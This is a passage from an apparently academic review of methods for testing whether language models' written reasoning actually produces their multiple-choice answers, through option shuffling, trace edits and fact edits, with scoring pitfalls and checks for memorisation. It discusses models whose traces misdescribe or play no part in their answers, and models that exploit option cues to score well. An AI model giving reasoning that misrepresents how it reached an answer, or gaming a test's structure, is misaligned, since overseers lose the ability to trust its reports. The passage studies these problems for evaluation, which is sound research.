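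Balepur and colleagues don't think choices-only success is always a flaw. They read 180 choices-only traces from three models and sorted the strategies. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Inferring a question from its possible answers takes some knowledge of the subject, and students with partial knowledge do similar things in exams.

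This reading is plausible, but it assumes that the traces reveal the model's strategy, which is still in doubt. A model that remembered the question from training could also write that it had inferred the question. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of leakage, although no guessed question matched the original word for word, and they treat the traces as soft evidence. A high choices-only score also doesn't show that a model relies on the same cues when it can see the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question than without it.

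Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, looked at the more realistic case where the model sees both. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and compared multiple-choice scores with scores on the same questions without options. Some gain from the options is inevitable, because a model can guess when it doesn't know. Their measure of exploitation subtracts that gain. With k options, it is equivalent to:

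exploitation = A_options − [A_free + (1 − A_free)/k]

A_options is the model's accuracy with the options, and A_free is its accuracy without them. The part in brackets is the score of a model that solves what it can and guesses the rest. For example, a model that gets 60% without options should get 70% with four options. If it gets 82%, the exploitation is 12 points.

Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do better than guessing would explain, and making the wrong options harder didn't reliably remove this advantage. When models reasoned before seeing the options and then only had to choose, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their ability on open questions.

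Part of the advantage comes from matching. A model calculates a wrong number that isn't among the options and picks the nearest one. Lanham and colleagues saw the same behavior when they planted mistakes in traces. In their example from the Huhulian question, a planted error leads the trace to 6%, which isn't an option, and the model answers 4.67%. The correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%, so a model that always picked the nearest number would have got the question right from a wrong calculation. It would also have passed every shuffle, even though its trace supported a different number from the one it chose.

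Raman and colleagues also make elimination harder by replacing one option with "No other option is correct". In one question out of k, the option they replace is the correct one. A model that has solved the problem should then choose the new option, while a model that eliminates may choose the least bad of the others. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 chose the new option in 58% of the cases where it was correct. The new option was correct in 85% of the cases where the model chose it, so the model wasn't choosing it just because it was unusual. Some of the other 42% may be ordinary mistakes in solving the problem, so they can't all count as failed elimination.

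### Does the answer change when the model reasons?

A more direct approach is to ask each question twice, once with written reasoning and once without. If the answers match, the model could apparently have reached its answer without the trace. Lanham and colleagues used the share of matching answers as a measure of unfaithfulness:

U = (1/N) × Σ 1[a(x) = r(x)]

Here a(x) is the letter the model chooses for question x without reasoning, and r(x) is the letter it chooses with reasoning. N and 1[…] mean the same as in the OSCR formula. In one family of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, U was lowest for the 13-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues concluded that on a given task, only models of a certain capability produce faithful reasoning.

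Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suspected that position bias explained the small models' high scores. A model that always chooses B has a U of 100% because it ignores the entire prompt, including its trace. In an extreme case, a version of Pythia with 70 million parameters gave the same answer with and without reasoning 99.6% of the time on the hard part of ARC, while its accuracy was about 24%. The same model had 100% accuracy on a version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in which the correct answer was always at A. After the options were shuffled, its accuracy was 26%.

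Their correction divides U by the same-letter rate under shuffling, measured without reasoning:

L = (1/N) × Σ 1[a(x) = a(x̃)]

corrected score = U / L

The symbol x̃ stands for the same question with its options in a random order. The test compares how often the model's answer letter stays the same when reasoning is added with how often it stays the same when the options are shuffled.

Four imaginary models with four options show what the correction does:

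| Model | U | L | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, with or without reasoning | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Always chooses B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses both times | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Guesses without reasoning, always right with it | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The first model gives the same letter after a random shuffle only when the correct option keeps its letter, which has a probability of 1/4, so its score is 1/(1/4) = 4. The second model always answers B, so its score is 1/1 = 1. Reasoning never changes either model's answer, yet the first appears four times as unfaithful as the second. The only difference between them is that the first gets the questions right.

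For one simple family of models, the corrected score is exactly four times the accuracy. Suppose a model always answers a share p of four-option questions correctly and picks evenly at random on the rest, and its reasoning has no effect on its answers. Its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/4. U has the same value, because the answers to the first group always match and random picks match a quarter of the time. L is 1/4, so the corrected score is U ÷ 1/4, or 4U. Reasoning has no effect in any of these models, but their scores range from 1 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1.

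Real models came fairly close to this pattern. The R² between accuracy and the uncorrected U, which is the share of variation that a straight line can account for, was only 0.025. After the correction removed letter preferences, R² rose to 0.74, so the corrected U mostly reflected accuracy.

Bentham and colleagues also tried a variant that gives the model one order without reasoning and another with it. The match is now between contents, so a fixed letter no longer helps. These are the results for the hard ARC questions:

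| Model | Same answer, same order | Same answer, different orders | Accuracy with reasoning, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 99.8% | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.1% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.6% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.8% | 75.2% | 77.0% |

The last two columns are almost the same, and the R² between them was 0.862 across all models and benchmarks. Bentham and colleagues preferred the division because the variant changes both the order of the options and whether the model reasons.

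The fourth imaginary model shows that this link with accuracy isn't inevitable. It is always right when it reasons, and it scores 1 because it depends entirely on its reasoning. The link was strong in these experiments partly because reasoning helped so little. With the options in their original order, reasoning raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 26.0% to 35.4% on algebra, but on the easy ARC questions accuracy fell slightly, from 92.4% to 91.8%. The models tested are old, and the pattern could be weaker for models that depend heavily on long traces.

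Bentham and colleagues advise against using the measure to judge faithfulness. They doubt that a model's reasoning becomes less faithful just because the model gets better at a task. A capable model may have internalized the steps it writes down, which would make its written reasoning post-hoc but not necessarily unfaithful.

Balepur and colleagues found that models usually give the same answer with reasoning as without it. They count this in favor of their traces, since it suggests that the trace reflects what the model would have done anyway. Lanham and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the trace didn't affect it. Both readings can be true, because a trace can accurately reflect a decision that it didn't cause. But neither follows from matching answers alone, because a model can give the same answer twice for different reasons.

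### Stable answers beside idle reasoning

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, an August 2026 study of medical questions, Xu, Gao and colleagues provided evidence that this combination is common, at least in smaller models. They edited the facts in each question by changing a patient's age or sex, negating a symptom, or reversing a word such as "mild" or "acute", then checked whether the model's new trace took account of the edit.

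On one question, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When "acute" was changed to "chronic" in the question, the model still discussed acute mountain sickness in its new trace and gave the same answer.

Over 10,615 such edits and 11 open models, the results were:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
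| Trace didn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, their combined judgments did not clearly rule out the original answer. The stable answers therefore aren't a problem in themselves. The problem is that when the answer stayed the same, the trace failed to mention the new fact about 91% of the time (72.9 out of 80.5), even though that fact changed the case the trace was supposed to be about.

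The 72.9% doesn't measure how many traces had no effect on the answer, however. If a patient's age makes no difference to which drug is right, a trace could leave it out and still lead the model to the answer. A trace could also use a fact without repeating it. To check for this, Xu and colleagues had another model judge whether the reasoning used the new fact in any form, and the figure was similar, at 74.3%. But no judge can detect a fact that the model considered and dismissed without mentioning it.

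The average also covers very different models. The figure was 94.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.9% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Two medical models wrote only about 21 words on average, which left little room to mention anything. Without those two, the overall figure was 68.5%.

Two further experiments suggested the same conclusion. In one, the researchers damaged the traces by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, altering numbers or inserting an irrelevant sentence, then had the models continue from there. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. In the other, nine open models answered without any reasoning, and the median change from their usual accuracy was a gain of only 0.4 points.

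Both experiments rely on average accuracy, which can stay level while many answers change. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam. Yet cutting the reasoning short changed more answers on LogiQA than on any other task except algebra.

Xu and colleagues call such traces "decorative" because they don't drive the choice of answer. They distinguish them from unfaithful traces, which misdescribe what did drive the choice. A decorative trace might still help a doctor check the answer, but it can't show the doctor that the model reached its answer by considering the facts in the trace.

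These results come from editing facts, not shuffling options. Xu and colleagues shuffled the options only for GPT-4o-mini, which isn't one of the 11 models in the table, so we don't know how many of the 72.9% would also have passed a shuffle test. But the experiments show how a model could pass one. If it associates "mountain sickness" with acetazolamide, it will choose that option wherever it appears, whatever the trace goes on to discuss.

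### Training a model to pass

Passing the test is even weaker evidence that the reasoning produced the answer if developers trained the model to give the same answer however the options are ordered. Permutation-aware GRPO does this directly. Ordinary GRPO compares responses to a single prompt, but this version puts responses to several orderings of the same question in one group and also rewards the model for choosing the same option wherever it appears.

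If a model always answers A, its responses to a question in any single option order are either all right or all wrong. Ordinary GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing. If the group instead contains one response from each of the four cyclic shifts of the options, the correctness rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The response in the order where A is correct gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. The model therefore learns to answer A less often when the correct content is in another position.

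This is a sensible way to reduce position bias, but neither reward depends on whether the trace affected the answer. A model can earn both by memorizing the answer content that goes with each question, settling on an answer before the trace begins, or learning to favor the longest option. Seeing each question's options in several orders may help it memorize. ACRE holds the trace fixed, shuffles the options, and rewards answers whose content stays the same. This includes the trace in the test, but the model can still copy a conclusion stated there.

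Invented numbers show how such training can weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose that, without it, models pass on 95% of the questions where the trace produces the answer and on 60% of those where it doesn't. A pass is then about 1.6 times as likely when the trace produces the answer, which is modest evidence that it does. If training raises the two figures to 98% and 96%, the ratio falls to 1.02, and a pass provides almost no evidence about whether the trace produced the answer. A pass still shows that the answer is stable, which may be all a user needs.

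The same problem arises when developers didn't intend to train for the test. Training on shuffled multiple-choice questions can make a model's answers stable, so an experimenter who wants to use a pass as evidence about reasoning needs to know how the developers trained the model.

### Tests that change the reasoning or the facts

An experimenter has to change the trace to find out whether it caused the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short after each sentence. They also had a model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, let the tested model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. At least 80% of these mistakes were plausible.

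They summarized each test as an area. Imagine a graph with the share of the trace that the model has seen along the bottom and the share of answers that match the original up the side. If the answers always match, the line runs along the top and the area above it is zero. The more the answers depend on the trace, the larger the area:

| Questions | Area, trace cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
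|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 points |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 points |
| ARC, easy questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

All of these figures come from one model, so they show how much the role of the trace can vary with the task. A stable answer to an easy science question would be very little evidence that the model relied on its trace. A stable answer to an algebra problem is more likely to have depended on the trace, but we infer this from the subject area rather than from the stability.

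Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with rows of dots, to see whether the model benefits just from having extra time to compute. Accuracy didn't rise above the no-reasoning level, so for that model, at least, the gain on algebra came from the trace's content.

The other approach is to change the facts in the question. Suppose the share of TV owners with at least four becomes 40% instead of 24%. The correct answer is now 40% of 30%, which is 12%. If the experimenter replaces 15.6% with 12% in the list, both the old and the new answers are available, and the same list can serve for a planted mistake in the trace. Four imaginary models that all pass the shuffle test then come apart:

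| How the model gets 7.2% | Options shuffled | Trace says 40%, question says 24% | Question says 40%, model solves it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers it | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Picks the second-smallest number | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Multiplies internally, then writes the steps | 7.2% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Multiplies in the trace | 7.2% | 12% | 12% |

Changing the question separates the models that use its numbers from those that don't. Changing the trace then separates the model that needs its written steps from the one that has already done the multiplication. Neither test separates a model that remembers the answer from one that picks the second-smallest number. The experimenter can do that by changing a wrong option, for example by replacing 4.67% with 9%. The model that remembers the answer should still choose 7.2%, while the other should now choose 9%.

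In the third column, a model that notices the mistake in its trace and corrects it will also answer 7.2%, so it will seem to have ignored the trace even though it read the trace closely. Letting the model write a few more sentences before it answers can reveal such a correction, although those sentences may not be faithful either. Cutting the trace short has a similar weakness. A model that normally relies on its written steps may be able to do the missing ones internally, so its answer stays the same even though the full trace would have produced it.

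## When does a failed test come from the question or the scoring?

If a shuffle moves "all of the above" from D to A, there is nothing above it. A model that then changes its answer has reacted sensibly to a broken question, but it still fails the test. A faulty grading program or a benchmark that the model saw in training can also produce failures.

### Options that can't move freely

Hanna and Feng found options like "all of the above" in 78 of their 1,140 MMLU questions. Such an option is last in only one of the four cyclic shifts, so even a perfect model might change its answer on all 78, or 6.8% of the set. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20.3% of the set, so these options could account for up to about a third of its changes.

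They can also produce results that look like position bias. In 41 of the 78 questions, the option of this kind was correct, and in 37 of those it was at D. When Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score each option alone, it was right on 77.4% of the questions with the answer at D, and on 82.6% once they left these questions out. The model never saw the options in a list, so position bias can't have caused its errors at D.

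The experimenter can update the letters in an option such as "both A and B" after each shuffle, and keep "all of the above" last while shuffling the rest.

Numerical options are a milder case. Exam writers usually list them in ascending or descending order, because a random order may make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, report that more than 95% of MMLU was in logical order, and suggest that models may benefit from this too. The figure probably covers only questions whose options have a natural order, since many of MMLU's options are phrases. Reversing the list is a useful control because it moves all four options but keeps the numbers sorted. If accuracy holds after a reversal but falls after a random shuffle, the loss of numerical order is a likely cause.

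A shuffle should change only the order of the options. *CoMAT* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's score with step-by-step reasoning fell by 14.96% on a set of algebra problems after the options were swapped. The experiment also added a random extra option, so the new order may not have caused the whole drop.

### Two defensible answers

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini that a son can build a Lego castle from instructions and a daughter can design a Lego garden to go with it, then asked which child is smarter. The model chose whichever child was listed first. The question doesn't give enough information to decide, so order may have broken a tie. Guan and colleagues point out that researchers might mistake such an answer for gender bias. But they asked only once in each order, and a model choosing at random would pick the first child both times in a quarter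 of such trials.

Exam questions can be defective. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, describe MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version of MMLU that addresses ambiguous wording, multiple correct answers and wrong answer keys. If two options are correct and a model picks whichever comes first, its answer depends on the order, but the order hasn't made the answer worse.

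To see how much ambiguity matters, an experimenter can ask experts who haven't seen the answer key to judge the questions on which the model changed its answer. The experts should also judge some questions on which it didn't, so that the experimenter can tell whether ambiguity is more common when the answer changes.

### Grading with the wrong key

If the scoring program doesn't update the answer key when the options move, a model that follows the content will score about 25% after a random shuffle of four options, regardless of its true accuracy. After a cyclic shift, a model that is 80% accurate would score only about 7% if its mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong options.

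A subtler fault is to map the answers back in the wrong direction. If a model answers D after a shift by one, a program that adds the shift instead of subtracting it will record A, not C. After a shift by two, adding and subtracting give the same letter, so a programmer who tested only that shift would miss the error. Over all 24 orders, the faulty program finds the right original option half the time, so a model that follows content perfectly gets a same-content rate of 50%.

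### Reading the wrong answer

Many programs take the most probable letter as the model's answer and never look at what the model goes on to write. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared this method with reading the written answer. They told four open models to reply to MMLU questions with a single letter:

| Model | Methods disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer | Variation, first token | Variation, written answer |
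|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The last two columns give the entropy of the chosen content over repeated shuffles, in bits. It is 0 if the model always picks the same content and 1 if its answers split evenly between two options. For the three models whose methods often disagreed, scoring by the first token made the answers look much less stable than they were. Gemma usually began with "Answer:" and the Llama models with a space, so the first token often wasn't a letter. Reading a later token helped only slightly. The written answers still varied with order, so the scoring method explains only part of the instability.

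Written answers can also produce a false pass. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions about moral scenarios, which gave it a perfect score for balance between answer letters. Refusals should therefore be counted separately.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a more extreme mismatch with newer models. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Qwen3-4B usually began by answering the quoted question instead. In one case it gave "A" nearly all the probability and the five numbers a combined total of about five trillionths. The program still rescaled those five probabilities to produce a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right. They improved when the researchers started the model's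 reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

Guo and colleagues propose checking the option mass, which is the total probability on the first tokens of the permitted answers. They suggest treating a median below one half as a warning. The check needs no answer key, so it would be easy to add to a shuffle test that ranks the letters A to D. A score can still be useful when the option mass is low. In another of their experiments, the model gave "True" and "False" almost no probability, yet comparing their probabilities still predicted fairly well whether the model's answer was correct.

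### A score that can only fall

An early study by Gupta and colleagues used a scoring rule that exaggerates the effect of order. They tested ten open models of the time on MMLU, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. For each shuffle, their new score counted a question only if the model answered it correctly both in the original order and after the shuffle. They then averaged the two results. Every model scored lower on this measure than on ordinary accuracy, by 6.2% to 27.2% of its original score.

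A score that counts a question as correct only when the model is right in both orders can never exceed the original accuracy, and is usually lower even if the model does equally well in each order. A model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% in each order but is right in both only 6.25% of the time, a relative drop of 75% with no position bias.

More realistically, suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/4, and it is right in both orders on p + (1 − p)/16 of the questions. If A is the original accuracy, the second figure works out as (5A − 1)/4. The last column below applies this formula:

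| Model | Original accuracy | Right in both orders | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |

The formula comes within four points of the reported score for all ten models. When the models were unsure, their answers may well have depended on the order of the options, but these scores are weak evidence that the shuffle made the models less accurate.

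The same applies to the larger drops on problem-solving subjects such as high-school mathematics. Gemma's score there fell by 42.9%, from 38.9% to 22.2%. Guessing alone would have brought it down to 23.6%, so the loss of numerical order can explain little of the drop.

### Questions seen in training

A model might learn in training that the answer to a particular question is C, without learning the content of C. After a random shuffle, it will be right on that question only a quarter of the time. If it has learned many such letters from an evenly balanced answer key, it will choose A, B, C and D about equally often, so it has no general preference for any letter.

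A second random shuffle can help to identify a model that has memorized which letter is correct for each question. Such a model loses accuracy when the experimenter first shuffles the options, but loses no more after the second shuffle. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a general preference for one letter or position should affect accuracy about equally in the original order and both shuffles.

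Reordering the options can also help detect the memorized text itself. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) measured the probability a model assigns to the whole text of a question and its options in each of the 24 orders. If the original order is the most probable, the method flags the question as leaked. By chance, this should happen for 1 in 24 questions, or 4.2%.

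In a test of the method, Llama 2 7B was trained on 500 MMLU questions, and the method then classified those and 500 others by whether they had been in the training. It classified 71.0% of the 1,000 correctly after one pass through the training questions and 90.9% after ten. But its reported precision and recall imply that after one pass it wrongly flagged about 98 of the 500 questions left out of the training, or 20%. In the same test with Qwen2-7B and CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark, it wrongly flagged only about 6%.

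One explanation is that Llama 2 had already seen some of MMLU. Another is that MMLU's options often have a natural order. A model may find "1, 2, 3, 4" more probable than "3, 1, 4, 2" without having seen the question before, so the 4.2% baseline is too low when the options are sorted numbers. It is also too low when they include "all of the above", which nearly always comes last.

Some results are too large to dismiss this way. Ni and colleagues flagged 42% of a Chinese medical benchmark for Qwen2-72B, almost ten times the share they flagged for models outside the Qwen family. They also tried to detect leaks without knowing the option order in the training data, by looking for any order with an unusually high probability. This was much harder, and accuracy was near 50% after one training pass.

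Hidayat and colleagues ran a similar test with four models, training each on 300 questions it had got wrong. On MMLU, the 24-order method had F1 scores between 79 and 85 out of 100, where F1 combines precision and recall. A version that compares only two options at a time did about as well. With ten options, it needs 90 comparisons, while the full method would need more than 3.6 million orders.

They preferred a third method, which asks the model to write out the options and checks whether it reproduces the original text. This method did at least as well on most of their tests and doesn't require the model's probabilities, so it also works on closed models. However, they trained each model for ten passes, and a question that a model saw only once might be much harder to detect.

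None of these methods can show that memory caused a failed shuffle test, because a model that memorized the correct content will pass. The experimenter also has to check whether the flagged questions lose more accuracy than the others. New questions provide a cleaner comparison. Ku's main test, a law-school exam, came out in April 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of all eight models. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on it and 98.8% on the older exams, so its scores on the older exams probably don't depend on memorized answers.

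### GPT-4o mini loses half its score

In an appendix to their audit of medical reasoning, Xu and colleagues report one of the largest shuffle effects for any fairly recent model. They wanted to check whether GPT-4o mini had memorized the benchmarks, so they shuffled the four options once for each of 200 questions per dataset. The last two columns are predictions for a model that always follows content, scored by a program with one of the two key faults described above:

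| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Same content | Predicted accuracy, key not moved | Predicted accuracy, mapped backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.5% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 25% | 42% |
| MedMCQA | 69.5% | 42.5% | 46.5% | 25% | 40% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 86.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 25% | 45% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini is highly sensitive to option position. But a general letter preference can't produce both its same-content rate of 28.5% on MedQA and its accuracy of 76.5%. Under the p, b, g model, that same-content rate means that GPT-4o mini followed the content on about 5% of questions. With a roughly balanced key, letter preferences and guesses would get about a quarter of the rest right, so its accuracy would be at most about 28.5%.

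Memorization of answer letters fits the numbers much better. If the model knew only the letter on some questions, knew the correct content on others and guessed on the rest, its accuracy after the shuffle should equal its same-content rate. Averaged over the three datasets, the two are close, at 38.5% and 39.3% respectively. But the model would need to have memorized only the letter for 59% of the MedQA questions and to know the correct content for only about 9%, which seems an unlikely result of training.

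The failure could also come from a scoring error. If the program didn't update the answer key after shuffling, the same-content rate would be 25% on every dataset, which is clearly too low for two of them. If the program mapped the shuffled options backward, the expected rates for those two match the results within the sampling error of about seven points. Their true rates would then be about 90% and 79%, which are unremarkable. On MedQA, however, backward mapping would give 42%, and the observed rate was 32%, so it doesn't explain everything either. There is no direct evidence that the program contained this or any other error.

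Results from other studies make a real collapse look doubtful:

- Guan and colleagues shuffled questions from MMLU and MedMCQA for GPT-4o mini itself, along with three other tasks. They describe the overall effect as "measurable declines", an odd phrase for a score cut in half. On the three other tasks, the model's F1 score fell by no more than five points without worked examples.
- Hanna and Feng's GPT-4.1 mini, a related model, kept the same content across all four cyclic shifts on about 80% of MMLU questions.
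- *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) shuffled six medical datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA. Average accuracy changed by less than one point for DeepSeek V3 and the small Qwen2.5-7B.
- *Medmarks* (2026) ran medical benchmarks once in the original order and twice shuffled. On one of them, GPT-5.1's scores varied by 0.03 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.02, although Grok 4's varied much more.

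Only the first of these tested the same model, and average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. A scoring fault seems more likely than widespread memorization, but this remains undecided.

The same-letter rate could probably show which explanation is right, but Xu and colleagues don't report it. If GPT-4o mini had memorized letters as described above, it should have repeated its letter on about 70% of the MedQA questions. If it followed the content and the program misread its answers, the rate should be near 25%. Xu and colleagues stored the answer letters from their runs on closed models, and each question's ID determined its shuffle, so they could probably calculate the rate without rerunning the model. Their main finding came from other models, so it doesn't depend on this check.

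### Checks for each fault

| Possible fault | Check | Result that points to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Options that refer to other options | Rescore without those questions | Many of the changed answers disappear |
| Lost numerical order | Reverse the list as well as shuffling it | Accuracy falls only after the shuffle |
| Two defensible answers | Have experts judge changed and unchanged questions without the key | Ambiguity is more common among the changed ones |
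| Key or answers mapped wrongly | Run imaginary models through the grading program | A model that follows content scores below 100% |
| First token differs from the written answer | Compare the two, and report the option mass | They often disagree, or the mass is below one half |
| Memorized letters | Try two random shuffles, then new questions | Accuracy drops once and then stays level, with no drop on new questions |

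The check with imaginary models takes little work, so it makes sense to do it first. The experimenter writes two short programs, one that always picks the correct content and one that always answers B, then grades both exactly as if they were language models. The first should have an accuracy and a same-content rate of 100% in every order. The second should have a same-letter rate of 100%. The orders should include a shift by one place, because a shift by two would hide the error of mapping letters to content backward.
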